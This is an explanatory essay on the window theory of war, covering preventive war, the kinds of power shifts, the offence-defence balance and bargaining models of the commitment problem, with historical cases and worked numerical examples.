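# The window theory of war: do temporary power advantages lead states to attack?

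## What the window theory says

Window theory is a theory in international relations. It holds that war becomes more likely when a state expects to grow weaker relative to a rival, because fighting now looks better to that state than fighting or bargaining later.

Suppose a state's army could probably defeat its neighbour's today, but the neighbour has begun rearming and will be stronger in three years. The two governments also have a border dispute that neither expects to settle before then. The state that is stronger now can fight this year with good odds, or it can wait and face the same dispute as the weaker side. The expected change in the balance of power is the only source of pressure to attack early, since the dispute itself has become no more urgent.

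*Relative power* here means a state's ability to win a war against a particular rival or alliance, and a *power shift* is a change in it. The *declining state* expects to lose relative power, and the *rising state* expects to gain it. A declining state may still be much stronger than the rising one. The political scientist Jack Levy pointed out in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) that a state whose capabilities are growing in absolute terms can still have a reason to act early if its adversary's are growing faster.

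A *window* is the period in which a state's relative strength is about to decline or is already declining. A *preventive war* is a war that a declining state starts to avoid fighting or bargaining later from a weaker position. The definition includes bargaining because decline can hurt a state badly even if no later war comes. In a later survey, *Preventive War*, Levy writes that a declining state fears losing leverage and facing greater demands from its rival, as well as fighting a war in worse circumstances. A limited shift in power can be enough to motivate a preventive war even if the rival does not overtake the declining state, especially if the shift carries the rival across a threshold such as the possession of nuclear weapons.

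In *Causes of War*, Stephen Van Evera (1999) stated the general hypothesis that war is more likely "when the relative power of states fluctuates sharply". A window gives the declining state a reason to hurry and the rising state an equally good reason to delay, but Van Evera argues that these effects cancel only in part because windows also damage diplomacy. A declining state has little use for a promise it will be unable to enforce once the other side is stronger, so the two governments may be unable to reach an agreement that both would like today. He also extends the theory to windows that exist only in leaders' minds, since a government that wrongly believes it is about to decline will act much as it would if the belief were true.

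### Preventive and preemptive war

This literature uses "preventive" and "preemptive" for different motives, although the words are close to synonyms in everyday speech. A state starts a *preemptive war* because it thinks the other side is about to attack and that whoever moves first will gain by it. This *first-move advantage* gives both sides a reason to attack, whereas a window, on the usual account, gives only the declining side a reason.

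Van Evera distinguishes a first-move advantage from a window by what each side would prefer. With a first-move advantage, both sides would rather move first than second, whenever the war comes. With a window, the declining state would rather fight now than later, whichever side moves first. Either can exist without the other. If two states have equal air forces that are not growing, and all the aircraft are parked in the open, whoever strikes first destroys the other's planes, but neither state has a reason to prefer war this year to war next year. If two states watch each other too closely for surprise to work, while one steadily outbuilds the other, neither gains by striking first, but the state that is falling behind still does better in a war this year than in one five years later.

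The two kinds of attacker also regard the war differently. Levy's preemptor would rather have no war but feels that it has no choice. A preventer wants the war, at least in the short term, though it may not want to be seen starting it. Levy's example is Germany in 1914. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg insisted to the military that they must let Russia mobilise first, because he worried about the reaction in Britain and about the German Social Democrats, who he believed would vote money only for a defensive war. Which side mobilises or shoots first is therefore poor evidence of who had the preventive motive. Levy concludes that the historian has to find out what the leaders wanted. Leaders' own words also need to be read with care, since a government that simply wants conquest can claim to be acting preventively.

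Van Evera had already drawn this contrast between one-sided and two-sided incentives in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984), and Levy replied that both halves of it were wrong. The incentive to preempt can be one-sided, because the stronger state in a crisis may be willing to take the first blow for the sake of its diplomatic position, as Levy thinks Israel was in 1973. Two states can also each believe that time favours the other, which gives both a reason to attack early. In 1870 France feared a rising Prussia while Prussia worried about French army reforms.

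Levy attributes such cases to error or to different measures of power. At least one side may misjudge the trend, or a global power may see its worldwide position decline while a regional power sees its regional position decline, which is roughly how he reads the United States and Japan in 1941. This seems right, and Van Evera's own evidence supports it, since he reports preventive reasoning on both sides in 1870 and again between Britain and France in 1754–56. When both sides measure a power shift correctly and in the same way, it gives only one of them an incentive to attack. But leaders act on what they believe about the shift, and those beliefs can give both sides that incentive.

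The line between prevention and preemption also becomes harder to draw as the time shortens. Levy classed Israel's air attack on Egypt in June 1967 as preemptive. Van Evera lists the same war among those with preventive motives, because the Arab armies gathering on Israel's borders would in time have doubled Arab strength, and Israeli officers estimated that each day of delay would add two hundred casualties if war came. Both descriptions can be true of the same decision, and Levy accepts that a declining state's position becomes more like a preemptor's the less time it has to find another remedy. He regards the combination of the two motives as particularly destabilising.

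### How the idea developed

The reasoning is much older than the theory. Thucydides wrote that the real cause of the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC was "the growth of Athenian power and the fear that this caused in Sparta". Cato wanted Rome to destroy Carthage while it was weak, because it might rise again. Machiavelli advised rulers to subjugate a weak neighbour promptly, before the neighbour had the chance to subjugate them. Bismarck called preventive war suicide for fear of death, but he had gone to war with Austria in 1866 partly because Austria's military reforms were unfinished and no other power looked likely to interfere.

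Modern historians used this reasoning to classify wars as preventive. Alfred Vagts surveyed such wars in a 1956 book. A. J. P. Taylor, at the end of his history of European diplomacy, wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started out as a preventive war", and Paul Schroeder called preventive wars normal and even common tools of statecraft. But as Van Evera observes, no one before the 1980s had proposed the underlying power shifts as a general cause of war that might make it more or less likely from one decade to the next.

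The word "window" came from the American defence debate. Van Evera dates it to the 1970s and reports that it has been attributed to James Wade, a US Defense Department official. The Soviet Union was then deploying new intercontinental missiles, and American analysts worried about a "window of vulnerability" in which a Soviet first strike could, in theory, destroy nearly all US missiles in land-based silos. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, argues that this fear was largely responsible for the American military build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s. A writer in *Air & Space Forces Magazine* objected at the time that the thesis was exclusively Western and that no Soviet authority could be cited for it. The early usage combined a temporary imbalance with a large first-move advantage, which the later theory treats separately.

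Political scientists took up the word in 1984, when the journal *International Security* published Van Evera's article on 1914 and a sceptical one by Richard Ned Lebow in the same issue. Van Evera credits Levy's 1987 article as the first published discussion of windows as a cause of war. Levy treated the preventive motive as a link between a changing balance of power and the outbreak of fighting, and argued that its strength depends on four expectations that a declining state holds about the future and about a war now. In his 1999 book, Van Evera went further and counted windows among the general causes of war.

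### What counts as a preventive war

Writers on the subject do not agree about which wars belong on the list, and a good part of the disagreement comes from definitions.

Vagts counted a war as preventive only if the attacker feared both declining relative power and a later attack by the opponent. The German historian Fritz Fischer added that the target must actually have intended to attack within a few years. By that standard Germany's war of 1914 was not preventive, which suited Fischer's argument that Germany was guilty of unprovoked aggression. Levy rightly called the definition self-serving. Prevention is a motive of the attacking state, so it depends on what German leaders believed about Russia, regardless of what Russia was planning.

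Van Evera's definition is broader than Vagts's. The declining state need only fear later disputes with its opponent, and it may simply aim to settle the issue by force before its bargaining position gets worse. Renshon and Schroeder use still broader definitions. Renshon counts any action a state takes to forestall a grave threat to national security, which can include a loss of status or prestige, and Schroeder includes wars to prevent a breakdown of international order. Levy limits the definition to a military response to an adverse shift in relative *military* power, because he thinks the broader versions group too many different causes under one name.

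The choice considerably changes the list of wars. Van Evera names about twenty with preventive motives, including Frederick the Great's attack on Austria in 1740, when the emperor's death had left Austria briefly weak, and the American declaration of war on Britain in 1812, when Napoleon was tying down British forces. Both attackers had a temporary advantage, but it is less clear that either much feared what would happen once it passed. A ruler who simply wants a province also has reason to attack while the opponent is weak. Levy's article usefully separates the gains from victory from the preventive motive. Those gains may be a powerful reason to fight, but a state would want them whether or not it was declining. By that test, it looks doubtful that the 1740 attack was preventive.

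The same problem affects claims about which states fight preventive wars. Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, concluded that declining authoritarian leaders have preferred preventive war and that no democracy has ever initiated one. But Van Evera's list includes Israel (1956 and 1967) and the United States (1812 and the 1991 war against Iraq). The two disagree less about wars between states of comparable strength, where Schweller's claim holds up best. Levy still thinks the claim is too strong and prefers the weaker hypothesis that democracies are more constrained.

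Levy prefers not to treat preventive wars as a type of war. The label combines a cause (the motive) with an effect (the war) and does not specify how much the motive must have contributed. If a war counts as preventive only when the motive was sufficient to cause it, Levy can think of no case that qualifies. If a war counts whenever it would not have happened without the motive, other conditions may have been just as necessary, as he thinks they were when Israel attacked Egypt in 1956. He therefore treats prevention as a motive or strategy that can be present to some degree in many wars, and uses the phrase "preventive war" mostly for brevity. This is the safer way to read the historical lists, because finding the motive in a war does not show that the war depended on it.

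### Do windows cause much war?

Van Evera calls windows "a potent cause of war". He found preventive motives in most of the wars he surveyed, and suggests that perhaps ten of them needed a window, or the perception of one, to get started. He also names the people who doubted it. The historian Marc Trachtenberg reported that diplomatic historians had generally given such military calculations a marginal role at best. A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler suggested that during power shifts it is the rising state that more often starts the war, which is close to the reverse of what window theory expects. And Lebow put the sceptical question in the title of his 1984 article, *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?*

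The two sides are sometimes arguing about different things. Levy noted that Lebow's comparison rests mostly on states that had a favourable military balance, and less on states that feared an approaching decline. A strong state can see a chance to attack without having any particular reason to think the chance will pass. If it stays at peace, that is evidence against the theory that opportunity leads to war, but weaker evidence against the theory that closing windows do.

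The evidence on Van Evera's side has a different gap, in that it does not show how often power shifts end in war. Taylor's remark, taken at face value, shows only how many great-power wars had a preventive motive. Some large shifts plainly did not end in war, such as when the United States overtook Britain at the end of the nineteenth century. Van Evera recognised that, if the theory is right, a direct test should find war more common in the places and periods with more and larger windows, and should find that states facing more of them fight more often. He left that test aside because measuring windows across history would take enormous effort, and instead studied three cases closely: Japan in 1940–41, Germany from 1933 to 1945, and the United States from 1950 to 1954. He chose the German and Japanese cases partly because their windows were very large. Cases like these can show that leaders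 reason about closing windows and act on that reasoning, but not how often a window closes without a war.

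## Kinds of windows and what opens them

A state should be much more tempted to attack in some windows than in others. In *Causes of War*, Van Evera sorts windows by what the declining state stands to lose, how long it has, and where the change in power comes from.

A *window of opportunity* is a fading chance to attack or coerce another state successfully. The United States had one in the early 1950s, when a huge military build-up gave it an advantage over the Soviet Union that American officials did not expect to last. A *window of vulnerability* is a growing exposure to attack or coercion by others, such as the one Japan faced in 1941 after an American embargo cut off its oil. A window can be both if a state expects to fall from dominance to helplessness, which is roughly what Van Evera thinks Japan's leaders expected.

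*Long-term* windows come from slow trends such as economic growth or rearmament, while *short-term* windows come from actions that change the balance quickly, such as calling up reserves or moving troops. In 1914 Germany saw a long-term window of about three years before Russia completed its planned build-up, and a short-term window of a few weeks before Russia could finish mobilising.

Windows are *internal* if the change happens inside a state, in its economy or armed forces, and *external* if it comes from diplomacy. Southern states seceded from the American union in 1861 partly because they feared that the North would outgrow them, an internal window. Turkey attacked Russia in 1853 partly because it had temporary backing from Britain and France, an external window.

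### Which combinations tempt a state most

Van Evera does not rank the combinations, but his cases suggest that an opportunity should be most tempting when vulnerability will follow it, because the state can then gain by attacking now and has reason to fear waiting. During the American window of 1952–54, American leaders expected their superiority to fade into parity with the Soviet Union, but they had little reason to think that Soviet power would later threaten American sovereignty. Van Evera cites this as one reason they did not start a war.

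A state with a window of vulnerability but no window of opportunity gains little by attacking now, because it cannot win now. It does better to look for allies or rearm, and Van Evera accepts that windows are less dangerous when these remedies are available. But both remedies take time, so a short window of vulnerability should be more dangerous than a long one.

A state is probably most tempted to attack when a brief external opportunity arises during a longer internal decline. Israel was in this position in 1956. Egypt had made a large arms deal with Czechoslovakia the year before, and Israel expected Egypt's military strength to jump. Britain and France were also willing, for once, to fight Egypt alongside Israel. The arms deal gave Israel a reason to fight before the Egyptian army had absorbed the weapons, and the alliance gave it a reason to fight that autumn. Either alone would have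 been easier to let pass, because a government facing a slow decline can put off war for another year without losing much, and a state that is not declining can ignore a lucky chance.

### What opens a window

Anything that changes relative strength can open a window, but the causes work at very different speeds. Unequal economic growth is among the slowest. If one economy grows at 5 per cent a year and its rival's grows at 3 per cent, the ratio of their sizes takes about 36 years to double. A government that sees such a trend has time to adjust.

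Arms races can change the balance within a few years, and they open a window when one side is slow to respond to the other's build-up. Japan secretly began a major naval build-up in 1937, and the United States began to respond in earnest only after France fell in 1940. Japan therefore had brief naval superiority in the Pacific in 1941–42, which its leaders knew would disappear because the American building programme was much larger than their own.

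Secrecy lengthens the delay before a rival responds. A state that arms in secret knows it has a lead that will shrink once its rival notices, while the rival may not know that anything has changed. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) argues that governments hide more and arm faster when they think conquest is easy, because they could then lose their independence if a plan leaked or they responded late. This would make windows more common in the periods when they are most dangerous.

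Mobilisation systems can open a window within days. A country that relies on reservists is much weaker before it calls them up than afterwards, so the balance between two such countries can shift sharply during a crisis if one starts mobilising earlier or does it faster. Standing forces reduce this shift. Such a window is hard to distinguish from a first-move advantage, because the state that gets ahead in mobilising has both moved first and gained a short-lived lead.

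A change of alliance can also alter the balance almost at once. In *Military Power and the Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes from 2018, Van Evera lists the American war with Britain in 1812 and the Japanese war with the United States in 1941 as examples of wars that followed shifts in alignment, then adds "indeed all wide wars". This last claim is broad for a line in lecture notes, but the reasoning is that each state that joins a war has fewer forces left to defend its other borders and possessions, which gives other states an opening.

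A state may use one power's distraction to attack another country. In late 1939 Stalin hurried to take bases from Finland while Germany was busy in the west, because he wanted them before Germany turned east. Weak states may also see windows. *The Paradox of Power Asymmetry* (2017) suggests that a weak but highly motivated state may challenge a *hegemon*, the leading power in the international system, when the hegemon is intervening militarily somewhere else. Wars also open windows after they end, because they leave the loser, and sometimes the winner, weak for a while.

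### Revolutions

A revolution can make a state look temporarily weak, and some of its neighbours may see the disorder as a chance for conquest. *Spirals of Suspicion*, a review of work on the subject, points out that revolutions also change the pattern of alliances and cast doubt on existing agreements. The same upheaval can therefore open both an internal window and an external one.

The political scientist Stephen Walt, who studied seven revolutions in *Revolution and War* (1996), does not think the shift in power alone explains the wars. A new regime's weakness might tempt others to attack it, but it also makes the regime less of a threat, which gives them less reason to attack. In Walt's view, a revolution that strengthens a state could also make war more or less likely, since the new regime might become more aggressive or might feel secure enough to leave its neighbours alone.

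In Walt's view, the deciding factor is how each side sees the other. As he explained in The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Road to War* (1996), the new government and the foreign powers both exaggerate the threat they face and how easily they could remove it by force. He calls this a "bizarre combination of optimism and paranoia". A foreign government thinks the revolution will spread if left alone but would collapse if attacked now. The most tempting kind of window combines opportunity with later vulnerability, and here the foreign government may be wrong about both.

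Walt thinks the errors are partly unavoidable. Exiles lobby foreign governments with misleading accounts of conditions at home, and the new regime's support is hard to measure. Foreign sympathy for its cause is just as hard to judge, because a few sympathisers abroad might be the visible part of a large movement or an isolated group of fanatics. Iraq attacked Iran in 1980, the year after the Iranian revolution, starting an eight-year war that caused a million casualties.

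Mark Katz lists the main wars that followed revolutions: the European war after the French Revolution, the foreign interventions in the Russian civil war and the Russo-Polish war of 1920, the Korean War after the Chinese revolution, and the Iran–Iraq War. Only some of these, such as Iraq's attack on Iran, were cases of a neighbour taking advantage of temporary weakness. In 1792 revolutionary France attacked Austria, and the politician Jacques Brissot argued for doing so because time was improving Austria's position and making France's worse. In November 1950 China attacked the American-led forces in Korea as they approached its border. A revolution can evidently make the new regime itself believe it has to act soon. Other revolutions, including those in Turkey, Mexico and the United States, led to no major international war, which Walt attributes partly to their less expansionist ideologies.

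### When a change in forces is not yet a window

A large loss of military strength relative to a rival may not matter in a war. Whether it does depends on the *offence-defence balance*, meaning how easy it is to conquer territory compared with holding it. One of Van Evera's measures is how large a resource advantage an attacker needs for a given chance of conquering its target. The causes he lists include military technology and doctrine, geography, social structure and diplomatic arrangements such as defensive alliances. He adds that conquest is almost never easier than defence, so "offence-dominant" usually just means that attacking is easier than normal.

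Van Evera illustrates the point with two states whose force ratio reverses from 1:2 to 2:1. If an attacker can win with less than a 2:1 superiority, the initially stronger state could conquer its rival before the shift, and the rival could conquer it afterwards. If an attacker needs a 3:1 superiority, neither state could conquer the other before or after the shift, so on Van Evera's account there is no window.

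Suppose an attacker needs *k* times the defender's forces to win. A state can then conquer its rival when its force ratio is at least *k*, and the rival can conquer it when that ratio is 1/*k* or lower. Both states are safe at any ratio in between. If *k* is 3, the safe range runs from 1:3 to 3:1, so a swing from 1:2 to 2:1 stays inside it. If *k* is 1.5, the safe range is only 1:1.5 to 1.5:1, and the same swing takes the state from being vulnerable to conquest to being able to conquer its rival.

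The rule also shows how the size of a decline determines the kind of window:

| Declining state's force ratio | If an attacker needs 1.5:1 | If an attacker needs 3:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 2:1 to 1:2 | Opportunity now, vulnerability later | No window |
| Falls from 2:1 to 1:1 | Opportunity only | No window |
| Falls from 1:1 to 1:2 | Vulnerability only | No window |

The required ratio also depends on what a state is trying to do. Japanese naval planners thought Japan had a chance of victory with a fleet half the size of the American one, because Japan would be defending against an attack across the Pacific and much of the American navy was in the Atlantic. They expected a ratio of 7:10 in late 1941, 5:10 in 1943 and 3:10 in 1944. Japan had the smaller navy throughout, but they expected it to fall below the required ratio only after 1943.

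Easy conquest makes preventive war more attractive in two ways. It makes a given decline more dangerous, and it gives an attack now a better chance of stopping the decline, because the declining state can overrun the rising one. When defence is strong, the declining state can expect to hold out even after it has weakened, and to fail if it attacks.

The political scientist James Fearon has argued against this view. If conquest is easy, losing a war may mean losing everything, so states ought to be more careful about starting one. Van Evera accepts that the argument is sound in theory but says very few policymakers in history have reasoned that way. Fearon's point is probably strongest for a state that has only an opportunity, because it can remain safe without going to war. It is weaker for a state that expects to become vulnerable, because that state risks total defeat later if it does nothing.

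The 3:1 example is slightly too simple, however, because it treats conquest of the whole country as the only outcome that matters. Many disputes are about a province or a strait, which a state with twice its rival's forces may well be able to seize. Such a state may also be able to make more effective threats. A shift that leaves both countries unconquerable might therefore still open a small window, and a rival's first nuclear weapons could open a large one without changing the ratio between the armies.

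### Real and imagined windows

The lecture notes give Van Evera's judgement that windows are "common in perception, rare in reality". In his book, he supports this with ten cases in which a state attacked because of a window that was unreal or too small to exploit successfully: France in 1792 and 1870, the United States in 1812, the Confederacy in 1861, Germany in 1914, 1939, 1940 and 1941, Japan in 1941, and Israel in 1956. He contrasts these with three preventive wars that benefited the attacker: Japan's in 1904, Israel's in 1967 and the American war against Iraq in 1991.

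This is good evidence that preventive war often ends badly, but weaker evidence that windows are rare. A state's relative power may really be about to fall even if the state cannot win a war before that happens. Japan's decline in 1941 was real, and Van Evera himself calls its window large, but Japan did not have a good enough chance of winning. Some verdicts also depend on when one judges the result. Germany defeated France in 1940, and that attack counts as a failure only because Germany later lost the wider war. The list also has a selection effect, because it leaves out governments that saw a window, real or imagined, and did not attack.

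Van Evera's broader point, that leaders often see larger windows than exist, is more convincing, and the force-ratio example suggests one way this can happen. A government can count both armies correctly and still see a window that is not there if it believes attackers need a 1.5:1 advantage when they really need 3:1. Van Evera thinks states often exaggerate how easy conquest is, so this mistake could be common. Better intelligence about the size of the rival's army would not correct it. He admits it is still a puzzle why governments make the mistake so often.

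### A state that is rising but expects to peak

The division into rising and declining states is harder to apply to a state that is still gaining strength but expects to stop soon. Egypt attacked Israel in 1973 partly to exploit a peak in its military capacity. Germany's rise in the 1930s was longer and can be traced through defence spending figures.

Britain and France's combined military spending was roughly six times Germany's in 1930 and twice Germany's in 1933. Germany overtook them in 1935 and spent about twice as much as they did in 1937 and 1938. By 1939 Britain and France were closing the gap. They also had more industry, with 17 per cent of world manufacturing output in 1929 against Germany's 11.1 per cent, so they could expect to regain the lead in weapons once their economies had fully mobilised. Van Evera dates a Franco-British window against Germany to the early and middle 1930s,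 and a German window against Britain and France to 1938–43.

His definition can cover this case because it includes states that are *about to* decline. A rising state loses its reason to delay near its peak, when waiting begins to put it at a disadvantage. Hitler's public language followed this course, from repeated assurances of peace in the early years of rearmament to open threats once Germany was ahead.

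A rival may expect the trend to reverse in its favor and still fear that the peaking state will attack in the next year or two. Van Evera notes that where power shifts back and forth like this, each state can come to fear that the other will attack when it has the advantage. He quotes Rousseau's remark that everyone is anxious to begin a war "at the moment that suits his own interest" because nobody can be sure of avoiding one.

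It is hard to tell when a state's advantage peaks. Germany's lead in annual spending was greatest in 1937–38, but its lead in accumulated weapons could keep growing as long as it outspent its rivals, which it was still doing in 1939. A state can also be near its peak against one rival and still rising against another. With so many measures to choose from, a historian who already knows the date of a war can usually find a peak close to it. It is safer to check whether leaders expected a decline before they chose to fight. Hitler did, since he was already arguing in late 1937 that German military superiority would not last.

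## When fighting now looks better than bargaining

A government that expects its country to weaken still has alternatives to war. According to Levy, how tempted it is to fight depends on four expectations: how fast the country's military power will decline, how far behind its rival it will end up, how likely a later war is, and how likely the country is to win a war now with acceptable losses.

The speed of the decline matters largely because the alternatives to war take time. A country can try to reverse its decline by reviving its industry, but Levy thinks this works better over the long term, so it suits a government that faces no great immediate threat. Finding allies may be quicker, but he suspects that great powers dislike depending on others for their long-term security because alliances tend not to last. An alliance also doesn't slow the rival's growth, which a war might stop.

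The size of the eventual gap determines how much the country stands to lose. Levy assumes that states give more weight to losses than to gains, and points to psychology experiments in which people did the same. If he is right, a government will take greater risks to keep a position than to acquire it.

Leaders who believe that a later war is certain compare fighting now only with fighting later, and don't consider peace as an option. Levy thinks this belief was a major reason for Frederick the Great's preventive motive in the Seven Years' War, which began in 1756. The belief also contributed to the elder Moltke's advice that Prussia attack France in 1867 and Germany attack Russia in 1887. Leaders who are less sure that war is coming may prefer a limited attack, since it carries fewer risks.

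Weak states may have the most to fear, but they rarely start preventive wars because their chance of winning now is low. Very good odds can also reduce the temptation to attack, because a state with an enormous advantage over a small but growing opponent faces no immediate threat and can put off the decision.

Levy adds that the motive also depends on leaders' attitudes to risk, the army's influence on policy and how secure the government is at home. Economic decline can weaken a country's army and its rulers' hold on power at the same time. He therefore expects that leaders who fear a rival will often also want to distract the public from trouble at home.

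These expectations explain why a government might prefer a war this year to a war in five years, but not why it would prefer a war to a settlement, given that both sides will lose a great deal in a war.

### Why the two sides do not strike a deal

Suppose two states dispute a province. The stronger state would win a war 60% of the time, and each side's losses from fighting would equal 10% of the province's value. After those losses, the stronger state can expect 50% of the province's value from a war and the weaker one 30%. Any peaceful division that gives the stronger state more than 50% but less than 70% therefore leaves both better off than war would.

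Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that settlements like this exist under very broad conditions. He concluded that essentially two things can stop rational governments from reaching one. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to credibly promise to keep the agreement.

Private information causes some wars, but it is not an obvious explanation for a preventive war, because both governments may see that one of them is growing stronger. Powell (2006) also argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that explanations based on information misread some cases. In the late 1930s, for example, Britain became less willing to accommodate Hitler as it learned more about his aims. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of satisfying Hitler if Hitler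 really wanted to annex land in the east.

The trouble with promises is more directly connected to a power shift. Van Evera described this difficulty, now usually called a *commitment problem*. A rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength to demand more, and no court or police force can hold it to a promise of restraint. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* points out that both states know such a promise would be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

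Powell argues that two states could settle a dispute over something they cannot divide, such as a holy city, by drawing lots. If one side would win a war with probability 0.6, a lottery that gives it the city with probability 0.6 offers both sides the same chances as the war without the destruction. But the loser would have to hand over the city afterwards, so Powell treats indivisible disputes as another form of the commitment problem.

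### A condition for preventive war

A simple model shows how large a power shift has to be before no credible deal can prevent a war. A rising state and a declining state dispute a prize worth 1 per year. The declining state would win a war now with probability *p*. If it waits a year, its chance of winning falls to *p* − Δ and stays there. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize permanently, but fighting lowers the declining state's payoff by *c* per year from then on. Both states value a benefit next year at δ times the same benefit this year, with δ < 1. The rising state makes the offers, and the declining state either accepts or fights.

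A benefit of 1 every year, starting now, is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ). War now is therefore worth

(*p* − *c*) / (1 − δ)

to the declining state. If it chooses peace, the most that the rising state can hand over this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year the rising state will offer just enough to prevent a war, and by then the declining state's prospects in a war will be worse. The best available peace is worth

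1 + δ(*p* − Δ − *c*) / (1 − δ)

The declining state fights if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives

*p* − *c* > (1 − δ) + δ(*p* − *c*) − δΔ

and collecting the terms gives the condition for war:

Δ > ((1 − δ)/δ)(1 − *p* + *c*)

This holds while Δ is no greater than *p* − *c*. After a larger fall, the declining state would lose more than it gained by fighting later, so the rising state could offer it nothing and still avoid war. The best peace would then be worth 1.

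Take *p* = 0.6, *c* = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. The threshold is about 0.056, so a drop in the chance of winning from 60 to 54 per cent within a year is enough to cause war. If the chance drops to 30 per cent, war now is worth 5 to the declining state and the best peace is worth 2.8. To make peace worth as much as war, the rising state would have to give up 3.2 in the first year, more than three times what the whole prize yields in that year.

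Both states would still be better off with a deal if they could enforce one. If war also reduces the rising state's payoff by 0.1 per year, fighting now is worth 3 to it. A permanent division of 55 to 45 in the declining state's favour would be worth 5.5 and 4.5, which beats war for both. But after a year, fighting would be worth only 2 to the declining state. The rising state could then cut the declining state's share from 0.55 to 0.2 without provoking an attack, and keep 0.8. The declining state can foresee this, so it rejects the 55–45 offer.

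In the model, war becomes more likely when states care more about the future, because the declining state would suffer its losses over many years while the rising state can credibly compensate it only now. If δ rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the threshold falls by about half, to 0.026. Higher war costs at first do surprisingly little to prevent war. Tripling *c* to 0.3 raises the threshold only to about 0.078, because the cost also weakens the declining state's threat to fight later, which reduces the share it can expect in peace.

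If *c* is greater than *p*, however, war is never worth starting, no matter how steep the decline. The declining state would lose more by fighting than it could expect to win, so it would do better to stay at peace even if it received nothing. A full nuclear exchange would presumably do this much damage, although a government might think it could attack without causing one.

### Fast and slow shifts

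The same decline can be harmless if it takes longer. Suppose the chance of winning still falls from 0.6 to 0.3, but in equal yearly steps. The rising state has to compensate the declining state for only one step at a time, and the largest payment comes in the first year:

| How the chance of winning falls by 0.3 | Share of the prize needed in the first year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 0.3 | 3.20 | War |
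| Two steps of 0.15 | 1.85 | War |
| Five steps of 0.06 | 1.04 | War |
| Six steps of 0.05 | 0.95 | Peace is feasible |
| Ten steps of 0.03 | 0.77 | Peace is feasible |

If the decline takes ten steps, the rising state gives up 77 per cent of the prize in the first year and 50 per cent in the tenth, and it never has to make a promise it would later want to break. Once the decline is over, it gives up 20 per cent per year. The declining state loses most of what it had, but at no point would it do better by fighting.

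More frequent negotiations would not change the result much. If the governments met every month, the shift in power between meetings would be smaller, but so would the prize available to compensate for it. In this example, a steady decline that starts at more than about five percentage points per year leads to war however often they meet. A sudden jump in the rival's strength, such as its first nuclear weapon, is more dangerous because meeting more often cannot divide it into smaller shifts.

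The threshold of 0.056 is low partly because the rising state makes all the offers, which lets it keep everything the two sides save by not fighting. Powell works through Fearon's model of preventive war, in which the declining state makes the offers and war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize. If both sides care enough about the future, war follows when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the fall in the declining state's chance of winning. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, that chance has to fall by more than 0.25 for war to follow.

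Letting the declining state make the offers has a similar effect with the numbers used here, raising the threshold from 0.056 to about 0.256. A fall of 0.3 in one step still leads to war, but only narrowly, because the best peace is now worth 4.6 and fighting is worth 5. Whether moderate shifts are dangerous therefore depends heavily on which side has the stronger bargaining position, which is hard to observe in real cases.

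Powell also gives a general condition that applies whichever side makes the offers. No division that both sides would keep to can prevent war if the amount the rising state could secure by fighting grows by more than the *bargaining surplus*, which is what the two states together save by avoiding war. In the example, the prize is worth 10 in total and war would leave the two states with 5 and 3, so the surplus is 2. If the rising state waits a year, the value of its option to fight rises from 3 to 6, or 5.4 after discounting. This gain of 2.4 is larger than the surplus, so no such division can prevent the war.

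The reasoning also applies within states. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and attempts by politicians to shield their policies from opponents who may later hold power. In each, people who are temporarily strong cannot rely on promises from people who will be stronger later, so they use their power while they have it, even though this wastes resources.

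A first-move advantage, like a window, can undermine a deal by making it unreliable later. Powell points out that a state which holds back to negotiate gives its rival the opportunity to strike first, and this shifts power towards the rival just as an arms build-up would. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the advantage undermines a deal only when a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher if it attacks than if it is attacked.

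These results seem to imply that slow economic trends cannot cause preventive wars, which would exclude many cases in the historical literature. Colin Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, reaches a different conclusion by changing one assumption. In the version of Fearon's model that Powell uses, the whole shift in power happens between the first and second periods, and the balance then stays constant. Krainin lets the shift continue over many periods.

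Suppose that, in the example used here, the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.2 in three equal yearly steps. The rising state's largest gain in any single year is 0.9, well below the surplus of 2. But over all three years, the value of its option to fight rises from 3 to 7, or about 5.1 after discounting. That is a gain of about 2.1, slightly more than the surplus. Even if the rising state gave up the entire prize for all three years, the declining state would get about 4.9 from peace and 5 from war.

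A test that covers only one year can therefore miss some wars when the declining state has bargaining power. But the ten-step decline stays peaceful even under the longer test, because discounting outweighs the rising state's growing strength. Krainin's change makes preventive war plausible when decline continues for several years, but it gives less reason to expect war when decline takes generations.

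### If the war settles nothing

The model assumes that a war decides the dispute permanently, but few wars do. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) follow the historian Geoffrey Blainey in holding that a theory of war should also explain peace. They object that existing theories of the commitment problem do not explain how fighting could solve it without destroying one of the states. If both states survive and the loser recovers, its promises will be no more reliable than before the war.

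This is a serious objection to the theory as an account of how wars end, but a war may be attractive even if its result is temporary. Suppose the winner keeps the prize for a limited number of years, the costs of fighting last equally long, and the two states then bargain again with the declining state at its weaker strength. With the one-step fall of 0.3, war is still better than the best peace if its result lasts at least three years, but peace is better if the result lasts only two. A government deciding whether to attack therefore needs to know both whether it would win and how fast its rival could rebuild.

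The model also treats peace as free, although a state may have to pay for large forces every year to deter its rival. If those forces cost enough, war can look better even when the balance of power is stable. Powell thinks President Eisenhower considered this in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the growing Soviet nuclear threat. Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship.

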